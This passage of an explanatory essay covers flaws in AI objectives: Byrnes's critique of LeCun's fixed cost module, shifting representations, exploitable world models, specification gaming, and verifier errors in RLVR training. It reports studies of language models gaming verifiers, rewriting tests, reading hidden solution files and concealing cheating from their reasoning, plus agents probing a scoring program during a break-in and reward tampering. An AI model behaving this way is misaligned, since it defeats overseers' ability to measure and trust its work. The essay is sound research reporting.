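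The paper's other drives are supposed to make the agent kind. To see how they might work, Byrnes imagines asking people to rate video from the robot's cameras on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby happy, is it in their company, is someone praising it, and is anyone in pain? Engineers would train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze the network and install it in the cost module. (The result would be a learned reward in a fixed place, since "immutable" describes what happens to the cost after installation, not where it came from.)

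A ward full of people strapped to beds, on morphine drips and deliriously thanking the robot, might get the top score on all five questions. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe the robot wouldn't do something of the kind, though he doesn't claim it would necessarily set up such a ward. The network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the robot has tried. The robot's search makes both tasks harder because it looks for whatever scores best, including anything the network overrates by mistake. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that likes watching films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain odd textures make a film enormously pleasing.

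Byrnes addresses the possible objection that people have selfish drives too and can still be good colleagues. He says that people also have drives towards kindness and friendship, and that a person without these drives may cooperate only while it is in their interest. He takes human brains as evidence that some suitable cost function exists, but says that nobody knows how it works.

Others have replied that a modified version of the architecture could be aligned. One proposal adds a module that records how much the social and self-interested drives usually contribute to each kind of plan. For example, saving power might normally decide how the robot moves its arm, while other people's happiness decides what it does with its day. If self-interest contributed unusually much to a plan for the day, the module would make the robot plan again. It would not have triggered replanning in the morphine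 ward, though, because the social drives produce the plan there. According to the proposal, the module could also fail, or the robot could tamper with it. Another suggestion was to train critics that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology and scientific reasoning. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinions counted.

LeCun expects ordinary engineering to deal with such problems. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful design and regulation have made safe. In an earlier online debate, which Parlons Futur reproduces, he said that if a superintelligent system did become a threat, people could build another solely to disable it. That second system would also need a cost function, though a narrower one. Byrnes thinks it is wrong in principle to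 compare these problems to unfinished engineering details. He likens the project to breeding a new intelligent species, where people would stop all other work until they knew how to make the species care about people. How much the two disagree depends largely on whether people could correct the first serious mistake.

### A fixed formula with changing inputs

In LeCun's paper, the perception module learns a representation from experience, and the intrinsic cost is computed from that representation rather than from the camera image itself. If the module keeps learning while the agent is in use, what the cost's inputs represent can change.

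One training method in the Harvard lecture maintains the variance of each number in the representation, so that the perception module can't make prediction easy by giving the same output for every input. Suppose one of these numbers is proportional to the distance to the nearest person, and training holds its standard deviation at 1. The robot starts in a warehouse, where these distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres. A value of 0.2 therefore means 1 metre, and the designer writes a guardrail that penalises any value below 0.2. The robot then moves to a small flat, where the standard deviation is 1 metre, and keeps learning. Once the scale has adjusted, 0.2 means 20 centimetres, so the unchanged guardrail lets the robot carry hot tea much closer to people.

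Retraining the perception module and world model from scratch can completely change what a fixed cost measures. If the new perception module puts brightness where the old one put distance, and the new world model follows the same order, the world model's predictions are as accurate as before. But the guardrail that was applied to distance is now applied to brightness, so it keeps the robot out of dim rooms.

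Engineers could freeze the perception module, but the robot could not learn to recognise anything new. They could let it change slowly and check the guardrails after every change, which would be laborious if the representation has thousands of numbers without obvious meanings. Or they could connect the cost directly to instruments such as a thermometer or a force gauge, as some of the drives in LeCun's paper would allow. A thermometer reading keeps its meaning, but no such instrument measures joy or distress. A planner also scores states that haven't happened yet, so it still has to predict what the instrument will read.

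A representation can also omit information that the cost depends on. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that his systems should discard the details they cannot predict, as the ideal gas law ignores the position and velocity of every molecule. This makes prediction possible, but whether a detail is predictable has little to do with whether it matters. If the robot can't predict when its owner will be embarrassed, training might discard the signs of embarrassment, and no cost computed from the representation could then penalise the embarrassment.

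Peter de Blanc studied a more drastic change in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists and what states things can be in. If engineers define the agent's goal in terms of that model, and the agent later replaces the model with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

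A cleaning robot's first model might have two states, "dirty" and "clean", with one sweep always cleaning a dirty floor. The cost function assigns 1 to dirty and 0 to clean. A better model represents dust in grams. The floor starts with 10 grams and a sweep removes up to 6, so the first sweep leaves 4 grams and the second leaves none. The old cost function doesn't assign a value to 4 grams.

De Blanc's approach, roughly, is to look for a translation between the two models that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible, and then to apply the old goal through it. If "clean" means no dust at all, the first sweep fails to clean the floor, which contradicts the old model. If "clean" means 4 grams or less, one sweep is always enough, as before. The second translation fits perfectly, so the robot sweeps once and stops. Its owner may have wanted the floor spotless, but the old model could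 not distinguish a spotless floor from one with a little dust, so the old goal does not specify which is required.

### The right cost with the wrong world model

Even a correct cost, reading a stable and complete representation, scores only what the world model predicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a definition for this case that parallels the definition of hackable rewards. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π if the world works as model *T* describes, with the reward function held fixed. Two models *T* and *T′* are exploitable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

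$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If *T* is the real world and *T′* is the planner's model of it, the planner prefers π′ although π is really better.

The main result is that if the set of policies contains an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two models rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this. The proof had to differ from the one for rewards because expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards but not of the probabilities in the world model. A small change in one probability affects how often the agent reaches every later state.

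The paper also shows that for any two policies that the planner's model puts in the wrong order, there is a faulty reward function that would put them in the same wrong order with a perfect model. However, a faulty model cannot always reproduce a mistake caused by a faulty reward function. Suppose the correct function rewards pressing one button and the faulty function rewards pressing another. No error in the world model could cause the same mistake, because the correct reward depends only on which button is pressed and not on what happens next.

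As with hackability, the definition counts reversals too small to matter, so the paper calls two models ε-exploitable if, under each model, its own policy is worth more than the other's by over ε. The paper examines how far ahead a planner can look before this becomes possible. The horizon is *h* = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate, so a rate of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities for any action in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

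In an example from the proof, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and has two ways of walking. One is perfectly stable. With the other, the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and once it falls it can never get up. The world model swaps the two, so δ is 0.01. Stable walking is worth *h*, and unstable walking is worth *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

| Discount rate | Horizon | Return of stable walking | Return of unstable walking |
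|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 |

The planner always chooses the unstable walk. As a result, it loses 8% of the possible return with a horizon of 10 steps and 91% with a horizon of 1,000, although the model is no worse.

The paper proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two models cannot be ε-exploitable if the horizon is at most

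$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If ε is 1, the reward for a single step, and the error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At that horizon the unstable walk is worth exactly 10 and the stable one 11. Making the model a hundred times as accurate, with an error of 0.01%, extends the safe horizon about ninefold, to 101 steps. The trade-off is better if the designer can tolerate losing 10% of the return instead of a fixed amount. The safe horizon is then about 12 steps at the larger error and about 1,100 at the smaller one.

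Since δ is the largest error anywhere, a model can predict almost everything well and still have a δ of 1. A robot that mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway is completely wrong about one action in one place. If the world and the model are both deterministic, any mistake about where an action leads gives a δ of 1. The formula then allows a horizon of only 1 + ε, or two steps in the example. This guarantee covers the worst case, so a planner that never goes near the glass door may be safe for much longer. Engineers usually judge world models by average prediction accuracy, which gives no such guarantee.

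Designers can reduce the discount factor γ to bring a planner within its safe horizon, but this also changes the goal, because γ is part of the return. A planner with a horizon of two steps will not accept a small penalty now for a large benefit next week.

When a plan's outcome differs from the prediction, the system in LeCun's design uses the difference to adjust its world model or its critic. Together with replanning at every step, this should correct most errors that the robot survives. But the walking robot learns which walk is stable only when it falls, and it can't get up after a fall.

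### Specifications met by breaking their assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a controller's specification as a formula in temporal logic. A program then either produces a controller that provably satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or reports that no such controller exists. The formula acts as a cost function with only two values, met or not met.

"Whatever the environment does" is usually too much to ask. Suppose a delivery robot has to carry parcels along a corridor that it shares with a cleaning robot. If the cleaner stops in the middle of the corridor for ever, no controller can deliver anything. The engineer therefore adds an assumption that the cleaner keeps returning to its charging dock in a side alcove, where it stays long enough for the other robot to pass:

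$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{docked} \;\rightarrow\; \Box\Diamond\,\text{delivered}$$

The symbols □◇ mean "again and again, without end". In words, if the cleaner docks again and again, parcels arrive again and again. In logic, "if A, then B" is also true whenever A is false.

| What the delivery robot does | Does the cleaner keep docking? | Do parcels keep arriving? | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|---|---|
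| Delivers whenever the corridor is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stands still, out of the way | Yes | No | No |
| Parks for ever in front of the dock | No | No | Yes |

The engineer wanted the first behaviour, but parking in front of the dock satisfies the formula just as well and needs no parcels. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck write in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind. Maoz and Ringert analysed a collection of existing specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016) and found that many allowed such strategies.

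Maoz and Ringert's tools search a specification for assumptions that the controller could force the environment to break, and show the engineer the smallest set that causes the problem. The engineer can then rewrite those assumptions. Here, the engineer might assume only that the cleaner keeps docking as long as nobody is blocking the dock. Parking in front of the dock would then make the whole formula false, because the assumption would still hold and no parcels would arrive. Replacing "if A, then B" with "A and B" would not help, because the controller would have to guarantee that the cleaner keeps docking, and the cleaner might break down.

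Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis method to accept only controllers that always leave the environment able to do what the engineer assumed it would keep doing. A controller that keeps the robot parked in front of the dock is rejected because the cleaner can no longer get in. They show that this requirement does not increase the problem's computational complexity by the usual measure.

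Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues had set a broader standard in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). A controller should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and should still try to meet them when the assumptions fail. It should keep trying when success is possible but not certain, and it should help the environment satisfy the assumptions if it can. They reviewed the approaches available at the time and found that none met all of these requirements.

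Majumdar and colleagues' requirement protects the cleaner's route to its dock only because the engineer mentioned the dock in an assumption. It still allows the delivery robot to park in front of a fire exit between deliveries. It also allows the robot to deliver just one parcel a year, because "again and again" sets no deadline.

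## Program-checked rewards in the training of language models

Many companies now train language models on a pass-or-fail reward, similar to reactive synthesis, where a controller either satisfies the formula or doesn't. The model answers a question, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely.

The idea has a precedent in GenProg, which repairs faulty software automatically. As *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) explains, GenProg starts with the faulty code and a set of tests, some of which the code passes and some of which it fails. It then searches for a change to the code and scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the tests that the changed code passes.

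*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried to use GenProg to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the numbers the program had been given. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

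In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs, counting a bug as repaired if the new program passed its tests. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), a later analysis accepted only 2 of the 105 as correct. That analysis, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* by Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), found that errors in the test-running software had let through many patches that gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs. It also found that most of the patches the systems accepted were incorrect and only deleted part of the program. The supplementary material describes Kali, a system that can only delete code. Kali passed the tests at least as often as GenProg and two similar systems, and produced more correct patches.

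*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* reports that its own version of GenProg correctly repaired only 5 of 224 bugs, though it notes that judging whether a patch is correct is partly subjective.

### How accepted errors gain probability

The modern method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the model's code against tests. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 to four answers out of ten and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.4. Training then makes the four accepted answers, each 0.6 above the average, more likely and the six rejected answers, each 0.4 below it, less likely.

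*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that program checks are narrow, since a verifier that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a sound argument. The paper says people often assume that program-checked rewards are robust because the checks are objective.

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A faulty function that starts its running maximum at zero passes all the tests, but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Before training, 10% of the model's programs are correct, 30% have this fault and 60% fail the tests. If each round of training doubles the weight of accepted programs relative to rejected ones, the shares change as follows:

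| Rounds | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| Limit | 25% | 75% | 0% |

When the pass rate rises from 40% to 100%, the faulty and correct programs both become two and a half times as common, because the verifier gives them the same reward.

A verifier might instead make errors at random, accepting every correct program and accepting any wrong one with a probability of one third. Before training, 30% of all programs are wrong but accepted, the same as with the first verifier. However, a wrong program now has an average reward of 1/3, while a correct one has a reward of 1. If the weights grow according to average reward, correct programs make up 53% of the total after five rounds and 92% after ten, and their share keeps rising towards 100%. Unlike the first verifier, this one does not consistently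 reward a particular mistake.

### Evidence that some noise is tolerable

Experiments with random errors mostly agree with this. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which verifier noise of up to 20% left the model's score on validation questions within one point of its score after training without noise. It also cites Rad and colleagues, who found that noise changes how long training takes but not its end result, as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

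Random checking errors still harm training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues added such errors when checking answers to school mathematics problems, and that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. When Egashira and colleagues made the errors systematic, on arithmetic tasks, the results ranged from a delay to a complete collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would occur.

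Li and colleagues looked for a property that might predict it. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every one. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. This kept the number of verifier errors constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

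Before training, about 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this fell to 2.5% after training, and the network's accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, it rose to 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%.

A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so if the verifier accepts "00" on one problem, training makes "00" a little more likely on the others too. Training on each problem where the verifier rejects "00" makes it less likely. A mistake therefore spreads if it earns a reward on almost every problem, and tends to die out if it earns a reward on only one. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared an error made almost no difference.

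The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, which makes each training step bigger, the proportion of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by as much as 38 percentage points. An engineer with time to fix only some of a verifier's errors should start with those the model already makes on many questions.

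### When the reward rises and correctness falls

In the table above, correct programs became more common despite the faulty tests. Li and colleagues explain that this is always so for one idealised form of training, which maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, *r* is the verifier's reward for answer *y* to question *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays what it was. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which compared weak test suites with stronger ones, fits this picture. By Li and colleagues' account, it suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the original model already wrote.

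In practice, engineers train with many small steps and often with little or no penalty, and the ratio can change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it changes for the worse. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and stays the same throughout. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then *p*(1 − *q*), and it falls whenever

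$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. If *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, correctness falls from 0.64 to 0.63. An engineer who sees only the verifier's verdicts sees an improvement.

Moya and colleagues also found the condition under which *q* grows:

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

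Each $\bar s$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of a group of answers. *G* stands for correct answers, *H* for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and *N* for answers it rejects. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q* because errors that are already common have more influence on the next step.

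The condition is easy to evaluate for a toy model that has just three possible answers, one in each group, and one adjustable number for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the share of errors grows whenever more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. In the example of the largest number in a list, three quarters are wrong at the start. Following the gradient exactly from there gives:

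| Pass rate | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 66% | 12.4% | 53.3% |
| 89% | 10.4% | 78.2% |
| 97% | 6.1% | 91.3% |

Correct programs become slightly more common at first and then decline towards zero, although the verifier accepts them all. If 30% of the programs had been correct at the start and 10% faulty, correct programs would have come to dominate instead. This suggests that a faulty verifier does the most harm on hard tasks, because a model that rarely finds the right answer will get most of its rewards for wrong ones.

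Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the questions, answers, verdicts and parameters in training cannot show whether any accepted answer is wrong. Training never uses the true correctness of an answer, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right, and an alarm based only on this record would go off just as often.

The proof doesn't apply to someone who reads the programs and knows what "largest" means, because that person has information the verifier lacks. Moya and colleagues propose having auditors check some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the direction of training. In their language model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

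### Listing examples in place of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested language models on puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and has to find a rule that separates those going east from those going west. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east.

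A standard verifier applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and checks the resulting directions. It also accepts an answer with no rule, such as a bare statement that train 0 goes east. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 no longer refers to anything.

The researchers used 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed the first check but failed the second. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 4 such answers, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. Some of these answers were plain lists, and others looked like rules but named particular cars. Across all models, 40 of the answers came from the easier half of the puzzles and 458 from the harder half.

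None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR gave answers of this kind. However, they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two versions of the open model Olmo 3 also gave no such answers, although their developers used RLVR. A later version, Olmo 3.1, had more of this training and gave 13.

A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the standard verifier and one with the renaming check. Both rewards had a maximum of 10. With the standard verifier, the written reward and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The written reward then kept rising while the other score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap. The experiment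 had one run per verifier and used one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

### A test that the model can edit

Unlike in the trains experiment, the model in Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026) can change the verifier as well as the answer. Changing the process that computes the reward, instead of doing the task, is called reward tampering.

The task is a number puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns both. The written reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The intended reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers calculated the intended reward for every answer but did not use it in training. The instructions ask for edited versions of both files and tell the model that it will be rewarded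 only if the test passes. A model that rewrites the test therefore defeats the purpose of the exercise without breaking a stated rule.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on the written reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, in which the models learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. About 1.2% of these solutions involved cheating. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, but the test relied on the same faulty check as the reward, so it could not filter out successful cheating.

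After this stage, several previously safe models began to cheat during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, two of them cheated more than 96% of the time and solved the real puzzles less often than before. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly ever cheated under the same treatment.

A share of 1.2% is far below the 50% that the toy model requires. But when a model cannot solve a puzzle, its only passing attempts may be the ones that cheat. The same edit to the test also works on every puzzle, so it is the kind of widely shared error that Li and colleagues found most likely to spread.

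One model that had learned from o4-mini's solutions nearly always disabled the test, while another that had learned to cheat without those solutions left the test alone and changed the puzzle into one it could solve.

Removing the cheating solutions before the preliminary stage worked best: cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Telling the model not to touch the test also reduced cheating, but with the stricter wording the model solved none of the puzzles. A third method subtracted a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever a program detected that the model had changed the files. Even with the largest penalty, a successful cheat earned more (0.25) than an honest failure (0). Cheating still fell below 20% and success at the puzzles kept improving, perhaps because honest solutions raised the average reward against which each answer was compared.

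The behavior also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where some of the trained models wrote code that fitted only the visible tests.

### Spoiling an exact verifier one part at a time

Most experiments compare a faulty verifier with a better one that may have faults of its own. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing a task with an exact answer. They used small programs that decide whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features determine each decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions, and the exact reward was high if it cited all the relevant features and no others.

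The researchers then made the verifier faulty in different ways and trained a model with each version for 150 steps. They also recorded the model's exact score, which started at 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Score it reported | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (average of two runs) | – | 0.871 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks that no relevant feature is missing | 0.974 | 0.692 |
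| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to cite too many features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its exact score, which combines precision (3/8) and recall (1), is about 0.55. Both faulty verifiers would give this explanation the maximum score, because adding irrelevant features never makes the cited set insufficient or incomplete.

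The verifier in the last row failed differently. From the start, the model almost always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group earned a reward of 1. Because no answer scored above the group's average, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and its explanations never improved.

Some faults did little harm. A verifier that could not distinguish between three closely related features still produced exact scores of 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs. Random errors in identifying which features the model had cited weakened the training but did not produce a new kind of behaviour. A verifier that used another language model as a judge also did well, although such judges have their own problems.

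Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training. They wrote sample explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of a pair higher. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. The verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough did so 20.8% of the time. Heavy random noise gave a higher rate, 30.8%, so the rate alone does not determine what happens. The result also depends on whether the verifier tends to score too high and whether the model can easily produce the behaviour the verifier overrates.

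In ten repetitions with different models and settings, the verifier that checked for sufficiency always did worse than the exact one, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The size of the difference varied, and five attempts to explain why had mixed results.

### Looking for errors before training

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by feeding it large numbers of awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. Ray wrote deliberately careless verifiers for arithmetic, requests to use software tools, and short programs, then tested them on generated wrong answers. The careless verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively, while Ray's stricter versions accepted none.

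These percentages describe bugs that Ray introduced himself, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. The effects of his successive repairs are more informative. His careless arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number it found in the text. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. All 28 remained after he added a check for contradictory final answers, but were eliminated when he made the verifier compare numbers more precisely.

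Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source verifier. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that his stricter rules counted as wrong. All 10 mentioned the right number in passing without giving it as the final answer. A stricter alternative accepted none of these but could read fewer answer formats, so in training a model might lose rewards for correct answers written in an unexpected way.

A simple search found the errors with very little feedback. Ray let it try answers from a fixed collection and gave it only the reward. In 94 of 100 trials, it took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the careless arithmetic verifier accepted, and in all 100 it took at most four. A longer search that kept refining high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.967, but only 15% of its answers were correct by the stricter check.

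Real test suites have similar gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of software bugs, accept an incorrect repair.

### Cheating by the most capable models

The strongest commercial models are harder to study because outsiders cannot see the rewards their developers used, but researchers can still test whether the finished models take shortcuts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and automatically recorded when a model used one. Across twelve models, the average rate of shortcut use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment, most models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder.

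In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder the model could find, with a note describing the files. Without further instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit instruction not to use solution or test files reduced it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs without further instructions, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

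Opening the files is not always an attempt to deceive. In one run without instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Cheating rates depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. In another test, where the only way to pass was to satisfy checks that contradicted the instructions, four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. The same four cheated on at most 2% of tasks in a third test.

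Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study in which a model with access to test files learned during training to rewrite the programs that graded it. As optimisation pressure increased, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its written reasoning.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a model passes a test by cheating, METR has to decide whether to count the run as a success, which gives a longer time horizon than counting it as a failure. The choice affected METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and METR said its figures for the model were not robust.

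METR also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. LeCun said the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, which is hard to reconcile with this motive unless they were simply asked to get a high score. The scoring program was part of an evaluation, so the finding doesn't show which training rewards, if any, had led the agents to investigate it.

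## What the system pursues and what it understands

The agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to target the scoring program, whereas the boat in the lagoon could only act within its game. An agent under a fixed reward might pursue the function as its designer wrote it, the signal that delivers the function's value, or what the designer intended. It might also pursue none of these and just have habits that earned reward in training. Nobody could tell these cases apart by watching the agent as long as the function matches the designer's intent and the agent can't interfere with the scoring.

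*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen reward function from interfering with the measurement of reward, for which it uses the older term "wireheading". Designers can address exploitation by writing a better function, but the paper argues that preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

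### Two routes from an action to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) presents the problem as a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the agent's action to the next state of the world, and another runs from that state to the reward. The diagram also includes the program that computes the reward, because it is a file on a nearby computer. An arrow runs from the program to the reward and, if the agent can reach that computer, another runs from the action to the program. The agent can then raise its reward by changing either the world or the program. The designer intended it to change the world, but an agent that maximises the reward it receives will choose whichever option gives it more.

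Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event increases the reward the agent observes. A chain of arrows in a diagram shows only that an influence is possible, but the absence of a chain means there is no influence. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive for tampering but cannot establish one.

Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In 1954, Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because certain sequences of actions physically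 replace the objective. It adds that an agent that has found such an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

### Judging the future by the present function

Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. The agent predicts future states as usual but scores all of them with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would replace that function. If Θ stands for the settings of the reward program and *k* is the present time step, the sum that the agent maximises changes from

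$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The vacuum cleaner earns a point per clean square at each step. It starts with ten dirty squares and has 100 steps. Suppose it can spend one step editing its reward program so that every later step gives it 1,000 points, however dirty the floor is.

| Plan | Score from the program running at the time | Score from the present program |
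|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 955 | 955 |
| Edit the program, then stand still | 99,000 | 0 |
| Edit the program, then clean the floor | 99,000 | 945 |

Under the present program, the edit is a wasted step. LeCun's planner, whose cost function can't be changed, already works this way, since it scores imagined states with the cost function it has. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a closely related design by Daniel Dewey. It says that an agent will work against every attempt to stop it from seizing its reward button, but that the problem vanishes with this design.

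However, designers often want to change the reward function themselves, and the remedy can interfere with this. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds, a goal area and a user. The designers want diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards the agent for bringing rocks to the goal area. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also walk onto two switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 or −1.

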